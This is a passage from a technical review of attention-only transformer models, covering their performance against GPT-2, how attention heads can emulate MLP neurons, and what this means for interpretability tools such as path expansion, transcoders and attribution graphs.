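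The residual connection also matters. Removing it raised the loss by 0.75 nats, but training did not fail. With the connection in place, the tables stayed far from the rank collapse that Dong and colleagues proved for stacks without residual connections. The lowest effective rank in any layer of the 20-layer model was 173 out of a possible 512.

Models with 48 attention layers trained without trouble, but adding layers didn't always lower the loss. With the same number of parameters, the loss was 2.168 with 8 layers, 2.134 with 20, 2.153 with 32 and 2.175 with 48.

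QK-normalisation is a reason to doubt that these models contain neuron-emulating heads in their original form. Such a head has an internal dimension of 1, and its query is the single number x·v. Normalising that number would leave only its sign, so the score on the bias token would no longer depend on its size. A larger head might approximate a neuron, but nobody has looked for one.

Ndubuaku and colleagues tracked the stable rank of the weight matrices during training, which is roughly the number of directions in which a matrix acts strongly. The stable rank of the query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training. That of the matrices that write to the residual stream kept growing until the learning rate began to fall. These were the output matrices of the MLP layers in standard models and of the heads in attention-only models. This suggests that the heads take over some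 of the storage that MLP layers normally provide, but the evidence is indirect because stable rank doesn't identify what a matrix has stored.

### Attention-only models against GPT-2

In *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) derive an attention-only model from the theory that each layer removes noise. They assume that each row of the residual stream is a point in one of several low-dimensional subspaces, plus noise. One head per subspace compares the rows within that subspace and adds a weighted average back, which strengthens the signal. They prove that the signal-to-noise ratio grows by a constant factor per layer for idealised random data and a softmax with a cutoff.

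The theory leads to a restricted head that uses the same thin matrix for queries, keys, values and output. Wang and colleagues trained models with these restricted heads and a model with ordinary heads on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and compared them with the smallest GPT-2 design. They then measured the loss on three other collections of text, without further training:

| Model | Parameters | Layers and width | LAMBADA | Penn Treebank | WikiText |
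|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted heads | 102M | 24 × 1024 | 4.70 | 6.03 | 4.65 |
| Restricted heads, larger | 182M | 36 × 1280 | 4.47 | 5.08 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary heads | 122M | 24 × 896 | 4.42 | 5.52 | 4.19 |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 12 × 768, with MLPs | 4.32 | 5.75 | 4.13 |

The model with ordinary heads is the closest match to GPT-2. It is behind by 0.10 on LAMBADA and 0.06 on WikiText, and ahead by 0.23 on Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. GPT-2 also has slightly higher accuracy on LAMBADA (40% against 38%) and on both parts of a test with missing words from children's books. The model with restricted heads is behind GPT-2 on two of the three collections, even with 182 million parameters.

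Wang and colleagues describe the model with ordinary heads as identical to GPT-2 except for the missing MLP layers, but their list of architectures shows that it also has twice as many layers and is wider. Deleting the MLP layers from GPT-2 would leave about 67 million parameters. The experiment therefore compares models with equal parameter counts, as Ndubuaku and colleagues do, and doesn't isolate the effect of removing MLPs.

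GPT-2's loss also fell faster during training. Wang and colleagues plotted loss against training steps, but a step of the 24-layer attention-only model takes about 17% more multiplications than a step of GPT-2, so the attention-only model would be somewhat further behind if loss were plotted against computation. Their conclusion that MLP layers contribute "only marginal performance gains" is fair for models of equal size after long training, but not for training speed.

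Results were similar for small models trained to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt. Attention-only models with 32 layers came close to a standard transformer with 16. The image results are harder to interpret because the models differ in size. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, an attention-only model with 15 million parameters reached 69.5% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer with 22 million.

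### Agreement between the studies, and the question of size

The 2025 and 2026 studies broadly agree, although they used different text, kinds of MLP layer and training methods. An attention-only model performs nearly as well as a standard model with the same number of parameters if it has more layers, but it needs more computation. In both studies, the size of the gap, and sometimes which model does better, depends on the text.

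The 20-block model of Ndubuaku and colleagues got 0.47 nats worse when they removed its MLP layers without replacing them. This contradicts a general claim that Wiegand and colleagues use to justify leaving out MLP layers, that removing them causes no significant loss of performance. They attribute the claim to 2024 work by Bermeitinger and colleagues.

All of these models are small. The largest has 182 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and those in the controlled comparison at equal parameter counts are all smaller. Many attention-only models used in research are much smaller. Wiegand and colleagues studied the effect of more training data on a one-layer, one-head model with 2.4 million trainable parameters and frozen GPT-2 embeddings. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes the development of a model with two layers, eight heads per layer and 3 million parameters.

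It is hard to predict how attention-only models would compare with standard ones at larger sizes. The gap held steady at 0.02 nats from 16 million to 57 million parameters, which is mildly encouraging for attention-only models. But large models store far more factual knowledge than these, and attention-only models seem weakest at recalling knowledge from their weights. Ndubuaku and colleagues expect a wider gap for larger models trained on text that demands more stored knowledge, and name this as the natural next experiment.

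## What does the equivalence mean for interpretability work on attention-only toy models?

Interpretability researchers rarely need an attention-only model to perform well, as long as they can understand what its weights do. Huben and Morris hoped that converting every MLP neuron into an attention head would make MLP layers interpretable in the same way. Whether this works depends on what makes attention heads interpretable.

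### What can researchers read when a model has no MLP layers?

Elhage and colleagues trace a text through the model from input to output. Let T be a matrix with one row per position and one column per vocabulary entry. Each row has a 1 in the column for the token at that position and 0 everywhere else. An embedding matrix E converts T into the starting residual stream, T E. An unembedding matrix U converts the final residual stream into logits, the scores from which the model computes next-token probabilities.

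A model with no layers at all has the logits T E U. It can use only the current token, so at best it approximates how often each token follows each other token. One attention layer adds a term for every head. If A₁, A₂, … are the heads' tables of attention weights, then

```
logits  =  T E U  +  A₁ T (E OV₁ U)  +  A₂ T (E OV₂ U)  +  …
```

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion because each term follows one path through the model. The product E OV U is a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry. It lists how attending to each token changes the logit of every next token. A second table of the same size, E QK Eᵀ, lists the attention score between any two tokens.

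Together, the two tables describe three-token patterns. For example, a head may attend from "in" back to an earlier "keep" and raise the logit of "mind". The tables also show errors that such a head can't avoid. If it raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because in its OV table the effect on the next token's logit depends only on "keep".

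With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers need ways to summarise them. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to look for heads that copy. Such a head raises the logit of the token it attends to, which tends to make the eigenvalues of E OV U positive. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying. Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies, because a head whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to.

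In a two-layer model, second-layer heads can use the output of first-layer heads in their queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Their main discovery, the induction head, depends on K-composition. A first-layer head copies each token into the row of the token after it. A second-layer head then compares the current token with these copies, attends to the position just after an earlier occurrence of the same token, and copies the token there. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in the text, the model can predict "Potter" after the next "Harry".

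The expansion is linear only if the tables A₁, A₂, … stay fixed. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice, recording the attention weights the first time and reusing them the second. The frozen weights then have to be explained separately, using the QK tables.

Elhage and colleagues expected their method to explain only a small part of a large language model. Attention layers hold a third of the parameters, and even these can't be fully understood without the MLP layers, because many attention heads interact with them. They concluded that "more complete understanding will require progress on MLP layers."

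### What do these tools reveal about a neuron-emulating head?

Huben and Morris quote that conclusion and suggest that researchers could reuse the attention tools on converted MLP layers. They don't try this on a model, but the matrices of a neuron-emulating head are simple enough to analyse by hand.

A plot of the attention pattern shows how far the neuron's gate, σ(x·v), is open at each position. One could make the same plot from the original neuron.

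The QK matrix contains only v. Multiplying v by the embedding matrix E gives E v, which shows how strongly each token activates the neuron. The OV matrix is v times w, and multiplying w by the unembedding matrix U gives the neuron's direct effect on each logit. Elhage and colleagues already give both products for ordinary MLP neurons in an appendix on MLP layers.

For a neuron, the eigenvalue test can give only one sign and one size, because OV has rank 1 and so has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, v·w. For the neuron in the earlier numerical example, with v = (1, 0.5) and w = (2, −1), this is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. With the token tables included, it is w U E v. If v and w pointed in random directions, about half of the 3,072 heads in a converted GPT-2 Small layer would pass as copying heads.

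The number v·w measures how the neuron's output affects the direction the neuron reads. Suppose v has length 1 and w = −v, so that v·w = −1. When x·v is large, the neuron adds about −(x·v) v, which erases the row's component along v. Elhage and colleagues noticed some neurons with nearly opposite input and output vectors, and some heads with large negative eigenvalues that attend mainly to the current token. They suggested that both may delete old information from the residual stream. The conversion explains why the two observations are related, since a neuron with opposed vectors becomes a head with a negative eigenvalue, although they had found both kinds without it.

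Measures of composition also add no information to what was available from the neuron's weights. Elhage and colleagues measure composition by multiplying an earlier head's OV matrix by the later head's QK or OV matrix and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. In a neuron-emulating head, the query and value lists are the same, so its Q-composition and V-composition with any earlier head are equal. Its K-composition is zero because its only key that matters belongs to the bias token, where earlier heads write nothing. This leaves one number per earlier head, which measures how much of that head's output falls along v.

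The attention tools apply to a converted neuron, but they recover only v, w and the gate. The hard part of interpreting a neuron is working out what the directions v and w represent, and rewriting them as matrices doesn't help with that.

### What happens when we freeze a neuron's gate?

Elhage and colleagues say the GeLU activation prevents them from treating MLP layers as linear, the way they treat attention layers. Converting the neurons to attention heads seems to overcome this. If we freeze the attention weights of a neuron-emulating head, the gate σ(x·v) becomes a constant and the head applies a linear map to the row.

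We could have done the same to a SiLU or GeLU neuron directly by recording its gate and holding it fixed, but the gate contains the nonlinearity we wanted to explain.

The "keep … in mind" example shows what this loses. Suppose an earlier head copies "keep" into the row of the current token. Let a be 1 if that row contains "keep", let b be 1 if the current token is "in", and let both be 0 otherwise. A SiLU neuron with a weighted sum of 10a + 10b − 15 raises the logit of "mind" only if both are present. On a text that contains both, the gate is σ(5) = 0.993. The table compares the neuron's true activation on other texts with what the frozen gate would predict:

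| Contents of the row | Weighted sum | Activation | Activation with the frozen gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep" and "in" | 5 | 4.97 | 4.97 |
| Only one of them | −5 | −0.03 | −4.97 |
| Neither | −15 | about 0 | −14.90 |

On the original text, path expansion credits "keep" and "in" with 9.93 each and the constant term with −14.90, which add up to the correct total of 4.97. But the neuron detects whether both words are present, and the frozen version replaces this with a sum. The sum implies that removing "keep" would push the logit of "mind" far down, when the neuron would actually switch off.

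Freezing attention patterns also limits the analysis of ordinary heads, since it leaves out why a head attended where it did, but it leaves more to study in a head than in a neuron. An ordinary head in GPT-2 Small can copy 64 numbers from any earlier position, and its OV table describes how they affect the logits. A neuron only adds a multiple of one fixed vector to its own row, so most of what is interesting about it is when it is active.

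### How many paths would there be?

Path expansion also becomes unwieldy with neurons. Without their MLPs and normalisation, the first two layers of GPT-2 Small have 13² = 169 paths, because a path can go through any one of the 12 heads in each layer or bypass them all along the residual connection. One of these paths is direct, 24 go through a single head and 144 go through two heads.

With neurons as heads, each of the two converted MLP layers offers another 3,072 + 1 routes. The number of paths becomes

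```
13² × 3,073²  =  1,595,922,601
```

or about 1.6 billion. One can reduce this number by treating each MLP layer as a single unit. With frozen gates, its neurons sum to one D-by-D matrix, and only (13 × 2)² = 676 paths remain. But that matrix is different at every position and for every text, so there is no fixed table to read.

A deep model has too many paths to list even without MLP layers. The 12 attention layers of GPT-2 Small have 13¹² paths, about 23 trillion, and including neurons raises the number to about 10⁵⁵. Elhage and colleagues could simplify their two-layer model because the paths through two heads mattered little, which they measured by rerunning the model with frozen attention weights and the longer paths removed. Leaving out longer paths would probably not work for neurons, because a neuron can respond to earlier tokens only if an attention head has first brought the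 information to its row, so every such effect passes through at least one head and one neuron.

### Are MLP layers hard to interpret only because they are large?

Huben and Morris anticipate the objection about numbers. GPT-3's MLP layers turn into about 500 times as many heads as its attention layers have, and they suggest that MLP layers may have been hard to interpret simply because there is so much more in them to interpret. If so, interpretability would mostly be a problem of scale.

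In February 2023, Huben presented this as much less certain than the construction itself and proposed a way to test it. Tools that work on attention-only models with 10,000 heads should work about equally well on standard models with 20 heads. The numbers roughly match because 20 heads of internal dimension 128 normally come with about 10,000 neurons. Nobody seems to have run this test, and its result would be hard to interpret because 10,000 ordinary heads are far larger than 10,000 neurons and do different things.

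A simpler check is to look at neurons one at a time. If the only problem is that there are too many neurons, a randomly chosen one should usually make sense. Ye and colleagues tested this on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They compared its neurons with the features of two kinds of replacement, sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's output from features, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder is a sparsely active MLP that learns to predict the original layer's output from its input.

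One of the researchers looked at 50 random units of each kind, without knowing where they came from. For each unit, the researcher read the ten texts that activated it most and judged whether they had a surface pattern in common (such as a particular word or punctuation mark), a broader concept, or nothing clear:

| Unit | Surface pattern | Concept | Nothing clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 6 | 8 | 36 |
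| Neuron, keeping only the 10 most active in the layer | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder feature | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Only 14 of the 50 neurons made sense, which suggests that the number of units isn't the whole problem. The transcoder result also suggests this, since 27 of its 50 sampled features made sense even though it has 16,384 features, compared with 9,216 neurons in the original layer. Most of that gain is in surface patterns, and the increase from 8 to 11 concepts could easily be chance.

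These are small samples with a single judge, and the results depend heavily on the standard used. For example, the annotators in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* found at least one pattern for every neuron they examined. Ye and colleagues also report an automatic test where a language model describes a unit, then uses the description to predict when the unit is active on new text. Neurons scored 0.71 and transcoder features 0.79, but neurons in an untrained model with random weights scored 0.68. Either Gemma's neurons are barely easier to describe than random ones, or the test isn't very sensitive.

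The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, so that a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features. In a February 2023 note attached to the 2021 paper, co-author Chris Olah wrote that he suspected superposition was the reason for the lack of progress on MLP layers. If this is right, the neuron is the wrong unit to study, and so is an attention head that implements a single neuron.

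Scale probably still matters, because even if every neuron in GPT-3 had one clear meaning, someone would have to work through 4.7 million of them. But the evidence suggests that better units of analysis would help more than tools for handling more of the existing ones.

### What does removing the MLP layers rule out?

Because attention heads can implement MLP neurons, removing MLPs from a toy model rules out nonlinear functions of a single row only if the heads, layers and fixed tokens are also limited.

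Many toy models have few attention heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a model with two attention layers, each with one head, trained to recall the label that came with an earlier item. It leaves out MLP layers because they are "neither necessary nor useful for the task at hand". With one bias token, a layer needs at least one head per neuron for exact emulation, so each layer of this model could emulate at most one neuron. The induction mechanism needs both heads, so using either to emulate a neuron would disrupt it.

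*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies models that are nearly as small. The task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with the name that occurs only once. One model has a single layer with two heads of internal dimension 4, and another has two layers, each with one head of dimension 8. The one-layer model's attention maps show that both heads attend only to the names. Neither head emulates a neuron, because it would then have to attend to the position it writes to.

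In models with more heads, what a neuron-emulating head can compute depends on its layer. In the first layer, it reads only the current token's embedding, plus the position if the residual stream contains it, so its output is a function of that token and position. Later layers then receive what amounts to a modified embedding, and a model with a different embedding table could provide the same vectors without any neuron.

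By the second layer, a token's row contains information from other positions, so a neuron can combine that information with the current token. A first-layer head could move "keep" into the row of "in", and a neuron-emulating head in the second layer could then raise the logit of "mind" only if both are present. Another could do the same for "keep", "at" and "bay". This would avoid the unwanted "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", which a single ordinary head can't do. It would require a constant term, a token to serve as the bias token and a way to ignore all other positions. Each combination would also need its own head, so a small model could implement very few.

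A researcher who described such a model as a collection of three-token patterns would miss this computation. Freezing the attention weights would also hide it, as in the table above.

### Do trained toy models contain neuron-emulating heads?

Trained models do contain the necessary parts. In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, an induction head that finds no earlier occurrence of the current token attends to a special start token and does nothing. The start token therefore acts as an "off" state, much like the attention sinks of larger models. They also describe a head in a one-layer model that attends either to the current token or to the one before it, and suggest that the heads that delete information may do so only in some cases. A head that divides its attention between its own row and the start token, and deletes something in proportion, would be a neuron with a negative v·w.

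A more specific candidate is head 0:5, in the first layer of a two-layer model. *Embryology of a Language Model* calls it the "current-token head". The study measures how changes in each head's weights relate to the model's loss on particular tokens, and analyzes each layer separately. In the first layer, the second main pattern involved the current-token head together with the two previous-token heads. In the second layer, it involved the two induction heads. The same grouping appeared in all four training runs, so the paper counts the current-token head as part of the induction circuit.

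We can't tell from this what the head computes. It may apply a fixed linear map to each row, or its attention to its own position may vary with the row, as a neuron's gate would. The head is also in the first layer, where a neuron could only modify the embedding, so even if it emulates a neuron, it probably adds little that the model couldn't have had otherwise. A head of this kind in the second layer would be more interesting.

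Standard scores for classifying heads can't settle the question. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which seems to study the same model, identifies previous-token and induction heads by scoring where they attend. It measures an induction head's contribution by replacing the head's output with its average output and checking how much less the model benefits from earlier text.

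A similar experiment could test whether a head implements a neuron. One would keep the head's OV matrix and replace only its attention weights with their averages. If the loss stayed the same, the head would be acting as a linear map. If the loss rose, one would then check whether nearly all the attention goes to the current position and the first token, and whether the log of the ratio between these two weights is a linear function of the current position's row. For a SiLU neuron, the weighted sum in the gate would also have to match the one in the values.

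There is some evidence that heads in larger models process their own position. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained sparse replacements for the attention layers of an 18-layer transformer. Some of the learned features attended only to the current token, which the researchers interpret as local computation by attention heads. Many more features did this when the replacement also had to account for the MLP layer. These results are again compatible with heads that only apply linear maps, because the replacement has its own nonlinearity and doesn't show whether the original heads supplied one.

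### How does the 2021 premise stand now?

In 2021, researchers could interpret the attention layers of a transformer, and the MLP layers were the obstacle. This has since partly reversed. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) write in *HeadVis*, an Anthropic paper about a tool for studying attention heads, that transcoders can replace much of an MLP layer's computation with sparse features that mostly have one meaning each. Nobody knows how to do the same for attention layers.

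Their explanation fits the neuron construction. A transcoder has the same architecture as the layer it replaces, and each of its units reads from one direction and writes to one direction. An attention head compares two positions along many directions at once, and Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of heads with internal dimension 1 can't approximate every real head well. A neuron-emulating head has internal dimension 1, attends to only two positions and always uses the same key for the second. Neurons therefore correspond to the easiest heads to describe, so tools that work on neurons may not work on heads in general.

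The transcoder that Ye and colleagues tested reproduces only about 64% of the variance in the layer's output, and about two thirds of its features have no close match among the directions the original neurons write. The unmatched features may be separate parts of what the neurons do, or they may be artifacts of training. The results don't show which, and the study cites earlier findings that sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features even for untrained transformers.

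Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output on a particular text. Jermyn and colleagues describe graphs in which the strength of a link is the sum of all paths through the attention heads between two features. This sum requires fixed attention patterns, as path expansion did in 2021. The graphs can therefore show what information moved, but not why the heads attended where they did. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, for example, the decisive step is which answer it attends to, and the graph doesn't explain that step because the attention pattern is fixed.

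Jermyn and colleagues consider this the main unsolved problem. They tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of query and key features, each reading a single direction, but couldn't match the patterns closely with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, all of them for various kinds of induction. They planned to try more complicated features next, each reading several directions.

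Single heads may also be the wrong units to study. When Jermyn and colleagues allowed each feature to use only one head's attention pattern, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They take this as evidence that attention features are often spread over several heads, as MLP features are over neurons.

Luger and colleagues found the converse problem in Claude Haiku 3.5, a head with several unrelated uses. It attends from a line break to the previous one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from "776" to "1" in the year 1776. A head can have several uses without superposition because it can write a different vector for each, whereas a neuron always writes the same vector and needs other neurons to show which use applies. This head could perhaps be split into three simpler ones, and Luger and colleagues suggest that as a good test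 for future methods.

Another of their heads shows how misleading attention patterns can be. In sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly, the country's name attended more to the wrong city than to any of the right ones 98% of the time. On ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". This looks meaningless, but an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the row of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The researchers could explain this only by combining the QK matrix with learned features instead of tokens. This extends the 2021 method, but a separate model has to learn the features first.

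The most developed methods for splitting up attention layers now use units that, like neurons, each have a single output direction. Luger and colleagues describe three such methods, two of which also learn or combine attention patterns for their features. One of these, the replacement layer of Jermyn and colleagues, can include a pattern in which every position attends only to itself, so the same kind of feature can represent either an MLP computation or the movement of information. This resembles Huben and Morris's idea of one format for both attention and MLP layers, although the units are learned features instead of the model's own neurons. The replacement layer's weakness is that it splits a head that copies many kinds of content, such as an induction head, into many features that might be easier to understand as one.
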